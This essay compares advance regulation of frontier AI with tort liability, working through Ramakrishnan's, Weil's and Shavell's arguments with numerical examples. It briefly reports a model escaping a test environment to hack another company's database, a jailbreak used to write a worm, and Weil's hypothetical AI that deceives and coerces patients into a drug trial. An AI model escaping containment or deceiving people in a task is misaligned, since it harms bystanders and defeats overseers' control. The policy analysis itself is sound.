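# Government or Independent Review of Frontier AI Before Release, Compared with Liability for Harm

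## What liability and advance regulation are, and what governs frontier AI now

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, along with the chatbots, agents and other systems that run on them. Only a handful of companies develop such models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The law has two main ways of dealing with the dangers. Under liability, which lawyers also call *ex post*, courts can make a developer pay after its model has hurt someone. Under advance, or *ex ante*, regulation, a legislature can give developers duties, and officials powers, that apply before any harm occurs. Many dangerous industries face some of each. A drug company, for example, needs approval to sell a new medicine, and a patient whom the medicine injures can often still sue. The dispute over frontier AI is about which of the two the law should mainly rely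 on.

### Where the harm can come from

A model is a mathematical function with a vast array of numbers, called weights. Developers start with more or less random weights and let a learning algorithm adjust them, first by having the model predict the next word in enormous quantities of text, then by further training that rewards good answers or completed tasks. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan describes each stage of this process in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Because models are trained this way, a developer learns what its model can do largely by testing it, and tests miss things. A little extra training or added software can bring out abilities that nobody saw before release.

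Harm can start well before a model is released to the public. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a contained test environment and hacked into another company's online database. Developers also use their newest models inside the company, mainly to speed up AI research, a practice known as internal deployment. A hostile state or a disloyal employee may also steal the weights.

In a closed release, people use the model through a website or a programming interface while the developer keeps the weights, so the developer can watch for suspicious use and cut off access. In an open release, the developer posts the weights for anyone to download. Anyone with modest technical skill can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the model. Some releases fall in between, as when Anthropic gave one powerful model to organisations that run critical infrastructure before offering it more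 widely. Even after a closed release, users find wordings that get round the safeguards ("jailbreaks"), and other companies adapt the model for their own purposes. A legal check that applies only on the day of public release would miss much of what users discover later, as well as any theft or laboratory escape that happens before that day.

### Liability: the case of the hospital

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for money. In the United States, judges have made most tort law, and it differs from state to state.

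Suppose a developer releases a model through a website. A criminal talks it past its safeguards and has it write a worm, a program that spreads by itself from machine to machine. The worm wrecks a hospital's computers, and a patient comes to harm because the equipment at her bedside fails. The criminal has disappeared. Hospital and patient sue the developer. (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, use a similar worm to show how existing law might apply.)

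Under **negligence**, the plaintiffs win only if the developer failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the damage. The court would therefore examine the developer's conduct, such as whether it tested the model for hacking ability and whether its safeguards were as good as its competitors'. Courts generally treat a departure from the industry's own safety standards as strong evidence of carelessness, and a breach of a safety statute as even stronger evidence. A developer that took reasonable care pays nothing, however bad the damage.

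The developer would also argue that the criminal's act breaks the causal chain between its own conduct and the hospital's loss. Courts now tend to accept that defence only where the misuse was unforeseeable, and AI companies have themselves warned of this kind of misuse, so it would be hard to call unforeseeable. But van der Merwe and colleagues note that foreseeability is flexible in practice and that some courts have shielded gun makers from suits over foreseeable shootings. Courts in different states could well decide the hospital's case differently.

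Liability also depends on the type of loss, because negligence law protects people much better against injury and property damage than against purely financial loss. If the intruder had only looked around the hospital's systems without damaging them, the hospital would probably have no negligence claim, even if checking the systems had cost a lot.

Under **strict liability**, a developer pays for the harm its activity caused, whether or not it was careful. American courts apply this rule to a few "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and are slow to add new ones. They also tend not to apply it to a maker once the dangerous object has left its hands. On its face, that limit would help a developer that posted its model's weights for download more than one that ran the model on its own servers, which is odd because an open release is harder to control.

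**Products liability** makes the seller of a defective product pay for the injuries the defect causes. It mixes strict rules with negligence-like ones, in proportions that vary by state, although people often call it strict liability. The hospital would argue that a model with such weak safeguards was defective. But no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service, and the doctrine applies only to products that are commercially sold or distributed. If the worm had instead escaped from the developer's own laboratory during a test, the hospital would have no products liability claim, though it could still sue for negligence.

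For now, as Ramakrishnan reads the law, ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers.

### Advance regulation: from disclosure to licensing

A year before the attack on the hospital, the model is still in development. What could the law require at that point?

In its lightest form, advance regulation could require only disclosure. The developer would tell the public or an agency how it tests for hacking ability and what it found, and could then release what it likes. A stronger law would require particular tests. A still stronger one would require a government body or an independent firm to examine the model, or at least the developer's own testing, so that nobody has to take the company's word. None of these requirements lets an official stop a release. That takes a power to block, under which the developer can release the model unless the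 authority intervenes. Licensing reverses this default by forbidding the activity until the authority approves it, so a slow or undecided regulator prevents release under licensing but allows it under a blocking power. Ramakrishnan puts disclosure duties at one end of the range and the intensive government involvement familiar from nuclear safety at the other.

Rules of this kind need penalties to enforce them. A fine also comes after the offence, which can blur the line between "before" and "after", but it is owed for breaking the rule, while damages are owed for causing harm. A developer that skips a required test owes the fine even if no hospital is harmed, but owes damages only if one is.

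Most of these tools were already under discussion in 2023, when Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early template for the field. Its 24 authors came from universities and think tanks, and from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They saw three difficulties that set frontier models apart: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, misuse of a deployed model is hard to prevent, and capabilities spread quickly once a model is released. They called for processes to set safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and enforcement through either a supervisory authority with power to punish or a licensing system. Their initial standards included risk assessment before deployment, scrutiny by outside experts, deployment decisions based on the assessed risk, and monitoring after deployment.

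In that proposal, Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models as those that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, because a rule that applied only after danger was proven would start too late. They admitted that the definition was too imprecise for a statute. They also wrote, in 2023, that the models then in use did not yet appear to have such capabilities. By June 2026, as Ramakrishnan records, OpenAI had reported that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

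### Ramakrishnan's argument

Most of Ramakrishnan's roughly ninety-page article defends a tort rule, so its ending may surprise readers.

Ramakrishnan starts from the fact that tort law governs frontier AI by default, because so little else does. Many scholars have favoured strict liability, products liability or vicarious liability (which makes an employer pay for an employee's wrongs), but he prefers negligence. One reason is that a general duty of reasonable care covers internal deployment, stolen weights and open releases, where more specialised rules are harder to apply. The other is that developers cannot charge for all the benefits their models provide. A model that can help a criminal break into one hospital's systems may help a thousand other hospitals find and fix vulnerabilities in their software, and the developer collects only part of that value. Under strict liability, the developer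 would pay for the break-in and get no credit for the repairs, so it might withhold a tool that does more good than harm, whereas a court applying negligence can take the benefits into account.

Ramakrishnan does think negligence law needs fixing. At present, if a carelessly built AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer has no negligence claim against the developer, because the loss is purely financial. He wants courts to recognise that developers have a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a human did them. Where a model has plainly malfunctioned, for instance by encouraging a user to commit suicide, he would let the case go to a jury without further proof that the developer was careless.

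Even with these repairs, Ramakrishnan argues, liability alone is "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse". It is inadequate because the threat of damages loses its force when the harm is so large that paying for it would bankrupt the developer. It is perverse because it gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose risks, even though society depends on them to find those risks. He considers statutes that might help, such as extra damages against a developer that hired no independent auditors, or personal liability for its directors, but doubts that they would be enough. He concludes that developers must have a legal duty to investigate and reduce the risks of their work, and that independent parties, "whether private firms or government officials", must have the legal power to make sure they do it properly before the risks turn into harm.

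It is less clear how much the independent parties would do themselves. In the journal article, they would ensure that developers investigate and mitigate risks properly. In the summary Ramakrishnan wrote for The ALI Adviser, they would "investigate, evaluate, and mitigate the risks" directly. A laboratory that runs its own tests needs a different budget and different access from an inspector who reads a developer's test reports.

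Ramakrishnan wants advance regulation alongside liability, so a hospital could still sue under his scheme. Regulation would replace liability only as the main instrument. He would keep lawsuits because regulators may come under the industry's influence, or simply know too little, when so much of the expertise is inside the companies.

Ramakrishnan's own emphasis has shifted. In May 2024, he, van der Merwe and other colleagues wrote that they would probably choose regulation over tort law if forced to pick one. That September, he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, and that detailed government commands might be premature before highly dangerous capabilities emerged. He now writes that such capabilities are emerging. The technology changed his mind more than any new legal theory did, so someone who doubts the danger has less reason to follow him.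 His article also makes a much stronger case about what liability cannot do than about what a regulator can do. The case for regulation needs both, and what a regulator can do depends on institutions whose design he mostly leaves to others.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil holds the main opposing view, that tort law should stay at the centre of AI governance. He would make that law much tougher, with strict liability for advanced AI and punitive damages, which are awards beyond the victim's losses.

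### The position in December 2026

American AI law in December 2026 is a patchwork, with more binding rules in the states than at the federal level. Courts have begun to hear tort claims over chatbots. Plaintiffs filed seven suits against OpenAI in California on a single day in November 2025, and Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle five others, so the case law is still thin. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The EU regulates foundation models under its AI Act. At the US federal level, six companies agreed on 29 September to a voluntary accord under which, in President Trump's words, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to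 voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Its points include independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Congress has stronger proposals before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three, one of them still a discussion draft, that would let the government block dangerous models. It adds that the one with full licensing would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, which suggests that the federal government already has more say over releases than the voluntary accord implies. An October draft from a House Democrat would also strengthen liability by making it easier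 for injured people to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

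## When economic theory prefers rules set in advance to lawsuits

Economists were comparing lawsuits with safety rules decades before frontier AI existed. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* and its more mathematical companion, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, shaped much of the later debate. Both were Harvard Law School papers from 1983 and appeared in journals in 1984. Shavell treats liability and regulation as different ways of getting a company that endangers other people to spend the right amount on precautions.

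### Shavell's four factors

Whether rules or liability work better depends partly on who knows more about the risk. If the people running an activity understand its dangers better than an official could, liability works better because it leaves the choice of precautions to them. Shavell gives the example of someone chopping down a tree in the back yard, where no agency could know how likely the tree is to land on the neighbour's garage. If officials know at least as much as the company, rules work better. Anyone can see the danger in driving explosives through a tunnel, and an agency with its own epidemiologists may understand a chemical better than the factory that uses it.

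The case for regulation is stronger when an injurer could not pay for all the harm it might cause. A company can lose no more than it owns, so the threat of damages gives it no reason to care how far a loss would exceed its assets. Shavell's examples are hotel fires and collapsing dams. The case is also stronger when an injurer might escape a lawsuit. A worker with lung cancer may never learn whether the workplace or a medical X-ray caused it. When thousands of people each lose a little, it may not be worth it for any of them to hire a lawyer.

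Liability costs less to administer than regulation, because courts act only after harm occurs. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, illustrates this with restaurant sprinklers. A sprinkler system costs $2,000 and cuts the risk of a $100,000 fire from 4% to 1%, so restaurants should install one. If each check for sprinklers costs $500, a regulator who inspects every restaurant spends that amount on each. A court checks only after a fire. Once the threat of damages has persuaded restaurants to install sprinklers, only 1% of them have fires, so the average cost of checking falls to $5 per restaurant. Shavell assumes that a court can check as cheaply as an inspector, which is generous to courts, but liability would still cost less even with considerable legal expenses.

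### The model, with numbers

Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, *h* the harm that an accident would do, and *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises. The firm's activity then costs society, on average,

*x + p(x)h*

and the ideal level of care makes that sum as small as possible. A firm facing liability looks at a different sum. If it has assets *y*, and victims sue with probability *q*, it minimises

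*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*

because it never pays more than it has, and pays nothing unless someone sues. (Liability here is strict.)

For example, suppose *p(x)* = 1/(1 + *x*), in arbitrary units. The first sum is then smallest when *x* = √*h* − 1. If the harm is 100, the best level of care is 9, which leaves a one-in-ten chance of an accident and a total cost of 9 + 10 = 19. A firm with assets of only 25 behaves as if the harm were 25 and spends 4 on care. Its accident risk is one in five, and the total cost rises to 4 + 20 = 24. A rich firm that expects to be sued after only one accident in four makes the same choice, because a quarter of 100 is also 25.

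A regulator can order firms to take care whatever their assets, but it doesn't know how much harm each firm would do. Suppose half the firms would do harm of 25 and the other half harm of 100, and the regulator cannot tell them apart. The right levels of care are 4 for the first group and 9 for the second. The best single standard is based on the average harm, 62.5, and comes to about 6.9, which requires too much care from the safer firms and too little from the dangerous ones.

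Now let the two instruments work together. Suppose every firm can pay in full, but victims sue only 64% of the time. For one firm of each kind, the results are:

| Arrangement | Care by the firm with harm of 25 | Care by the firm with harm of 100 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 4 | 9 | 28 |
| Single standard alone | 6.9 | 6.9 | 29.6 |
| Liability alone | 3 | 7 | 28.75 |
| Liability plus a standard of 4 | 4 | 7 | 28.5 |

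The modest standard raises the safer firm's care to the right level. It doesn't change the dangerous firm's behavior, because fear of lawsuits already makes that firm spend more than the standard requires. Shavell therefore finds that combining a standard with liability can work better than using either alone, and that the best standard is often lower than it would be without lawsuits. In his example, where harms range from $10,000 to $100,000, the best standard without liability is $86.12 of care. With liability for firms that have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of facing suit, it drops to $70.

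Combining a standard with liability does not always help. If the chance of a lawsuit in the worked example falls to one in four, the dangerous firm would spend only 4 without a standard. The best standard goes back up to 6.9, and at that level liability changes nobody's behaviour. If instead every firm can pay and every victim sues, liability alone produces ideal care. The published version, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell 1984), concludes that neither instrument is necessarily better and that using both is generally advantageous.

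Nobody can write down *p(x)* for a frontier model, so the equations cannot settle the policy question. They do show which facts would matter.

### Who knows more about frontier AI

In May 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues argued on the legal website Lawfare that tort law should have a "subsidiary" role, filling in until regulation arrives and supporting it afterwards. Three months later, Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that regulation should instead supplement tort law. Weil's case for liability rests heavily on knowledge.

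Weil starts from the fact that developers impose risks on strangers without paying for them. The usual remedy for climate change is a tax, because carbon dioxide emissions are easy to measure but it is extremely hard to trace a particular loss to a particular emission. Weil thinks AI is roughly the reverse. It is hard to say beforehand how much danger a developer's decision adds, so a tax would be guesswork, but harm can more often be traced to the system that caused it.

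A developer that expects to pay for harm will also look for the cheapest ways to reduce the danger, using engineers and information that no agency has. Officials would have to write and keep updating rules for a technology they understand less well than the companies do, and even capable officials would make some rules too strict and others too lax. Weil adds that rules work well for spreading established safety practices but poorly for getting companies to invent new ones. Invention matters here because nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe. A jury may lack technical training, but unlike a regulator, it decides after a particular system has failed in a particular way.

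Weil (2025) also argues in *The case for AI liability* that legislators need some consensus about a danger before they can agree on costly rules against it, and that they have very little consensus about AI. Liability can operate without it because damages are owed only when someone is hurt.

This last argument is weaker than it seems, because liability still depends on the developer having a roughly accurate view of the risk, even if society doesn't have to agree about it. The developer chooses its precautions beforehand, using its own estimate. In the worked example, a firm that estimates the harm at 25 when it is really 100 spends 4 instead of 9, even if it is rich and certain to face a lawsuit. Shavell extends his model to a case like this, in which the regulator knows something about the harm that firms do not, and finds that the case for regulation becomes stronger when firms underestimate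 the danger.

Van der Merwe and colleagues give a reason to expect developers to underestimate risk. The companies keenest to release a model will tend to be those that judge their own models safest, however irrationally. They compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the prize. To address this, Weil proposes making developers buy insurance, so that the insurer, a more cautious company, also has to judge the risk. He admits that this is "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and advance regulation.

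A stronger reply to Weil is that developers do know more, but a regulator can be useful without knowing better than they do. An official needs to know that a particular safeguard works before ordering a developer to install it, but needs to know much less to order the developer to find out whether its model can write a worm like the one that hit the hospital, and to hand over the results. The developer chooses the methods, and the government learns some of what the developer knows.

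Van der Merwe and colleagues had already suggested in 2024 that legislatures could require developers to investigate and document risks. Ramakrishnan now centres his proposal on a duty to investigate, and quotes an earlier article he wrote with Dean Ball, which describes reducing uncertainty about the risks as arguably the chief task of frontier AI regulation for now. In the worked example, the regulator settles for 6.9 only because it cannot tell a harm of 25 from a harm of 100. A duty to investigate aims directly to reduce that uncertainty. But officials still need the expertise to recognise a careless investigation, and somebody must act on the findings before they protect anyone.

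The same distinction makes sense of Ramakrishnan's change of mind since 2024, when he thought detailed rules might be premature. Dangerous capabilities are now emerging, but by his account understanding of AI safety "remains nascent". Waiting has become riskier, but officials are not obviously better placed to dictate safeguards than they were, which is a good argument for starting with investigation. He also wants a legal duty to reduce the risks. Weil's objection applies more strongly to that duty, because somebody has to decide how much reduction is enough.

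Courts can lack knowledge too. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, assume that courts make mistakes. Unpredictable verdicts discourage firms from useful activity, so society may benefit from gathering some information about risk beforehand and setting standards based on it. Juries seem likely to make such mistakes when deciding whether a developer's safety testing was good enough, particularly since, as van der Merwe and colleagues note, many of the leading experts have close ties to the companies. Weil would avoid the problem through strict liability, under which the court doesn't have to decide what reasonable care required.

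Administrative cost, the other factor that can favour liability, matters little for frontier AI. Inspecting restaurant sprinklers is expensive because there are so many restaurants. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an agency could examine each one individually instead of applying a single standard that fits none of them. Finding people able to examine them would be harder.

### Harms that never reach a court

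Developers may be unable to pay for a catastrophe, which favours advance regulation. They may also avoid being sued for much smaller harms, because victims may not know whom to sue. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a thief who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never find out that AI was involved, let alone which model. Even if she does, there may be several possible defendants, from the developer to the firm that adapted the model. Losses spread across many people or several states are also hard to litigate. Election interference may do real damage without causing anyone an injury that a court can compensate.

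Weil accepts that liability cannot cover some harms. In one of his examples, Meta publishes a model's weights, Chinese developers learn from them and catch up, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a system that hurts someone. No court would make Meta pay for that harm. He concludes that some direct regulation of open releases may be justified.

The form of release also affects how easily a victim can prove her case. If the hospital's attacker used the model through the developer's website, the developer's logs may have recorded it. If he downloaded the weights and ran them on his own machine, there may be no evidence connecting the worm to the model. Ramakrishnan points out that the need to prove causation gives developers a reason to prefer open release, the riskier kind. Negligence law partly offsets this incentive, since a court may find that an open release was itself careless.

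Even if the hospital can prove which model wrote the worm, in a negligence suit it must also prove that the developer's carelessness caused the harm. If the developer skipped a round of testing, the hospital must show that the testing would have exposed the weakness and that the developer would then have fixed it or held the model back. Nobody can determine this by examining the model's weights. Weil, in an article that Ramakrishnan discusses at length, treats this difficulty as a reason to prefer strict liability.

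Ramakrishnan replies that courts have faced this difficulty before and have often relaxed the burden of proof. When a company fails to warn of a danger, courts may presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. In a 1998 federal appeal, Judge Guido Calabresi went further, writing that if an act was negligent because it raised the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happened, a jury may find that the negligence caused it. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain refused to turn back for a sailor who had fallen overboard and was last seen more than five hours earlier. The court awarded full damages even though nobody could show that a search would have saved him.

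Judges tend to be most lenient about proof of causation when the defendant was clearly careless. Ramakrishnan therefore suspects that strict liability could make some cases harder for plaintiffs to win, though he calls this speculative. A judge who has heard no evidence of carelessness may be less willing to let a case with weak evidence of causation go to the jury.

These precedents answer the worry about skipped tests fairly well, but they don't help a fraud victim who never learns that a model helped to empty her account. When harms are scattered or untraceable, lawsuits remain unlikely under either liability rule, and on Shavell's analysis that favours rules set in advance. Lawsuits would be very likely if a worm escaped from a developer's own laboratory and wrecked millions of machines, because many people would want to know where it came from.

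Even those lawsuits could be slow to influence other developers. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a case can take years or even decades to reach final judgment, and that most viable claims settle before then, so courts rarely get to clarify the law. Weil wants legislatures to write the liability rules into statute before cases arise. He argues that companies respond to the damages they expect, even before a court awards any.

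### Whether negligence can reach the decision to release

A company can be careful in everything it does and still do too much of it. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, gave an early account of this difference between levels of care and levels of activity. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store for the view. The extra miles endanger pedestrians for very little benefit, but hardly any judge would let a jury find the detour negligent if he drove well. Under strict liability he would pay for any accident on the way, so he would have a reason to take the short route.

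In the worked example, the harm is 100 and the ideal level of care costs 9, which leaves an expected loss of 10. Under strict liability, a developer bears both the cost of care and the expected loss, so it releases its model only if the release is worth more than 19 to it. Under negligence, a developer that has taken proper care owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it releases its model if the release is worth more than 9 to it. It would therefore release a model worth 15 to it, even though the release costs society 19.

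Weil believes frontier AI has this problem. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, he observes, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth making or whether a lighter car would have done. He expects courts in AI cases to ask similarly narrow questions, such as whether the company used established safety techniques. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that negligence law "has no purchase" when the danger comes from behaviour that current science can't predict or prevent, because there is no precaution the developer should have taken.

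Ramakrishnan thinks this is wrong about the law, because releasing a model that might do serious harm, when nobody knows how to prevent it, can itself be a failure to take care. Lord Reid said in a 1951 English case that if a ground cannot host cricket without substantial risk, nobody should play cricket there. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Judges excuse the truck driver because society accepts the ordinary risks of driving, and Ramakrishnan sees no similar acceptance of releasing dangerous AI. He thinks a developer that told a jury its model's behaviour was impossible to prevent would risk punitive damages, and he found no case in which a developer had tried that defence. When the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after talking with ChatGPT,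 sued OpenAI, for example, the company answered that it had tested the model thoroughly.

Ramakrishnan has the stronger argument about what courts *can* do, but it is less clear what they would do with a frontier model. The Pennsylvania rule concerns a drug that nobody should take, whereas a frontier model is likely to be useful to many people. Ramakrishnan himself wants courts to count those benefits and sometimes to dismiss claims early to protect them. OpenAI's answer also fits Weil's prediction quite well, since a dispute over whether the company tested enough is the narrow inquiry he describes. The harder case would involve a developer that had taken every known precaution and released a dangerous model anyway.

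Strict liability would make that developer responsible for the harm, but it doesn't account for benefits that the developer cannot charge for. Suppose the model worth 15 to its developer also provides 10 in such benefits to hospitals that use it to repair their software. Society gains 25 at a cost of 19, but strict liability still keeps the model off the market. Weil would address such cases by subsidizing beneficial kinds of AI development. Ramakrishnan objects that a developer could take a general subsidy and still remove any capability that might lead to a lawsuit. Only a subsidy for particular capabilities would change that, and whoever ran it would have to know which capabilities do more good than harm. This is close to the knowledge that Weil doubts regulators have, and an authority that could block releases would also need it.

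## Harms larger than a developer can pay for

In Shavell's model, the threat of damages deters a company less if it could not pay them in full. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Even a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars is judgment-proof if its model could do a trillion dollars of damage. Ramakrishnan argues, with two numerical examples, that negligence handles this problem better than strict liability.

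### One trillion dollars or five

In the first example, a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a new model in two ways. The safer way carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in property damage. The riskier way carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage, but earns more if nothing goes wrong.

Suppose the developer has $800 billion and would earn an extra $5 billion from the riskier release. The safer release causes an average of $10 billion in damage and the riskier one $50 billion. Each carries a 1% chance of a disaster that would take everything the developer has. Under strict liability, the developer's expected loss is therefore $8 billion either way, so it chooses the riskier release for the extra $5 billion. Under negligence, it can avoid that expected loss by being careful, so it will choose the safer release and give up the $5 billion if it is confident that a jury would find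 the safer release reasonable and the riskier one negligent.

This works only up to a point. If the riskier release earned an extra $10 billion, the developer would choose it under either rule, even though society would be $30 billion worse off.

Ramakrishnan also expects the liability rule to affect who makes decisions inside the company. Under negligence, the company's chief lawyer can tell management that better testing offers some protection from ruin. Under strict liability, the lawyer can't make that argument, so more of the decision is left to businesspeople and programmers, who may be less cautious.

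Some advocates want strict liability for these cases. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill that would apply it when a frontier model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or causes $1 billion in property damage. A large developer could pay for harm near these thresholds. Ramakrishnan's objection still applies to larger harms, and the bill's summary lists no duty to carry insurance or hold assets.

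### A safety programme that no lawsuit makes worth buying

In Ramakrishnan's second example, given in a footnote, a developer with $5 billion in assets has a 2% chance of causing $200 billion in harm. It can buy a basic safety programme for $10 million, which cuts the risk to 1%, an advanced one for $50 million, which cuts it to 0.5%, or a comprehensive one for $200 million, which cuts it to 0.1%. Ramakrishnan doesn't calculate the total cost of each option. The figures below do so, in millions of dollars, by adding the price of the programme to the average loss that remains.

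| Programme | Cost to society | Cost to the developer under strict liability | Under negligence, if courts require the advanced programme | Under negligence, if courts require the comprehensive programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic | 2,010 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Advanced | 1,050 | 75 | 50 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 400 | 205 | 200 | 200 |

Society does best with the comprehensive programme. But a developer that does nothing expects to lose only $100 million, which is 2% of its $5 billion, so no liability rule can make it worth spending $200 million to avoid that loss.

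Under strict liability, the developer buys the basic programme. Under negligence, it buys the advanced programme if courts treat that as reasonable care, because it then pays $50 million and owes nothing more. On the footnote's own numbers, negligence does not lead the developer to adopt the comprehensive programme, although the footnote says it provides "a significant rational incentive" to do so. If courts insist on the comprehensive programme, the advanced one no longer protects the developer in court, so it goes back to the basic one and is less safe than it would be under a less demanding court.

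Even the move to the advanced programme would be worthwhile for the developer only if juries were fairly predictable. If it were sure to lose in court with the basic programme, it would still need a better than 60% chance of winning with the advanced one. The comprehensive programme would be worthwhile only if the developer had more than $30 billion in assets, assuming a negligence rule that required that programme, or more than $37.5 billion under strict liability.

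Ramakrishnan says the problem remains severe under either rule, since litigation is expensive and courts make mistakes. Correcting the footnote weakens his case for negligence a little and strengthens his case for advance regulation. The developer could easily afford the comprehensive programme out of its $5 billion. If it were certain to be caught without the programme, a $150 million fine would be enough to make it adopt it, because it would owe the fine while it still had money. The regulator would have to know that the programme was worth requiring, and the fine would have to be large. California's 2025 frontier AI law limits penalties to $1 million per violation. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) contrasts this limit with the state's earlier attempt to legislate on liability.

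### Which developers could not pay

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the most detailed account of developers' finances. It asks whether each developer could survive a sudden bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that Cristian Trout thinks commercial insurers could cover for one company. He has a professional interest in the answer because he works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. He found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could survive it and that many start-ups could not. For OpenAI and Anthropic, it depended on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster. Both companies have grown a great deal since then.

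To his surprise, Trout concluded that inability to pay was not the industry's main problem. He puts more weight on the race for market share, founders' overconfidence, and the fact that safety research benefits competitors as much as the company that pays for it. He does not think the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident.

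Trout's and Ramakrishnan's claims are compatible because they concern harms of different sizes. Trout chose $20 billion because it is about as much as insurance can cover, whereas Ramakrishnan's examples begin at $200 billion. A company that could comfortably pay $20 billion may still be unable to pay for a catastrophe ten or fifty times as large.

### Gambling for resurrection

Liability can also make a developer more reckless after it has caused harm. Suppose a company with $5 billion has already caused a disaster and expects a court to order it to pay $10 billion. If it takes no new risks, its shareholders will end up with nothing. It could instead rush out a new model that has a 20% chance of earning $10 billion and an 80% chance of causing another $20 billion in harm. If the bet succeeds, the company can pay the judgment and keep $5 billion. If it fails, the shareholders still end up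 with nothing. On average, the shareholders gain $1 billion from the bet, while society as a whole loses $14 billion.

Economists call this gambling for resurrection. Ramakrishnan worries about it because tort cases take so long. A developer in financial trouble may have years between learning of the harm and the final judgment, when racing faster towards superhuman AI is its best hope of survival. He thinks negligence liability reduces the temptation somewhat, since the developer might win the case and a jury may hold further recklessness against it. A government bailout would not remove the temptation, because managers can expect to lose money, status and power if the company fails, even if the state rescues what is left.

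Companies near ruin can still be careful. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which owners also care about the future profits they would lose if the company failed. The company may take even more care than a firm that could pay in full if lawsuits are the main threat to its survival, but it takes less care than the simple judgment-proof model predicts if the main threat is poor profits. A start-up losing billions while trying to keep up with its rivals looks more like a company threatened by poor profits.

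### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter the worst outcomes. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he writes that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. Human extinction, for example, would leave nobody to sue. He proposes collecting the money earlier. When a system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, the developer would pay for that harm and also for having risked the catastrophe.

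Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. Nobody intended this. A system with the same fault that planned further ahead might have behaved well until it could do something far worse.

*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives Weil's formula for the punitive damages that one plaintiff would receive:

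*S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)*

*N* is the expected harm from outcomes too large to compensate. *CP* is the plaintiff's loss, and *CT* is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct, so *CP/CT* is her share of that harm. *EP* measures how closely her kind of injury is tied to the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only a tenth. *EA* is the average of this measure across all compensable harms.

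Weil supposes that the system in the clinical trial carried a one-in-a-million risk of human extinction. If eight billion lives are worth $10 million each, then *N* is $80 billion, even without counting future generations. If the developer should have expected $100 million in compensable harm and one patient's loss is $2 million, her share is 2%, so she receives $1.6 billion in punitive damages. If her injury is only half as closely tied to the extinction risk as the average injury, she receives $800 million.

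The incentives work only if *CT* is the harm the developer should have expected, not the harm that occurred. Weil suggests at one point that courts could add up the actual harm. But if there was only a one-in-ten chance of any such injuries, the developer would then expect to pay only a tenth of *N*. Using the expected harm corrects this because it makes the awards ten times as large. In the example, they would come to $800 billion, and the developer might be judgment-proof again.

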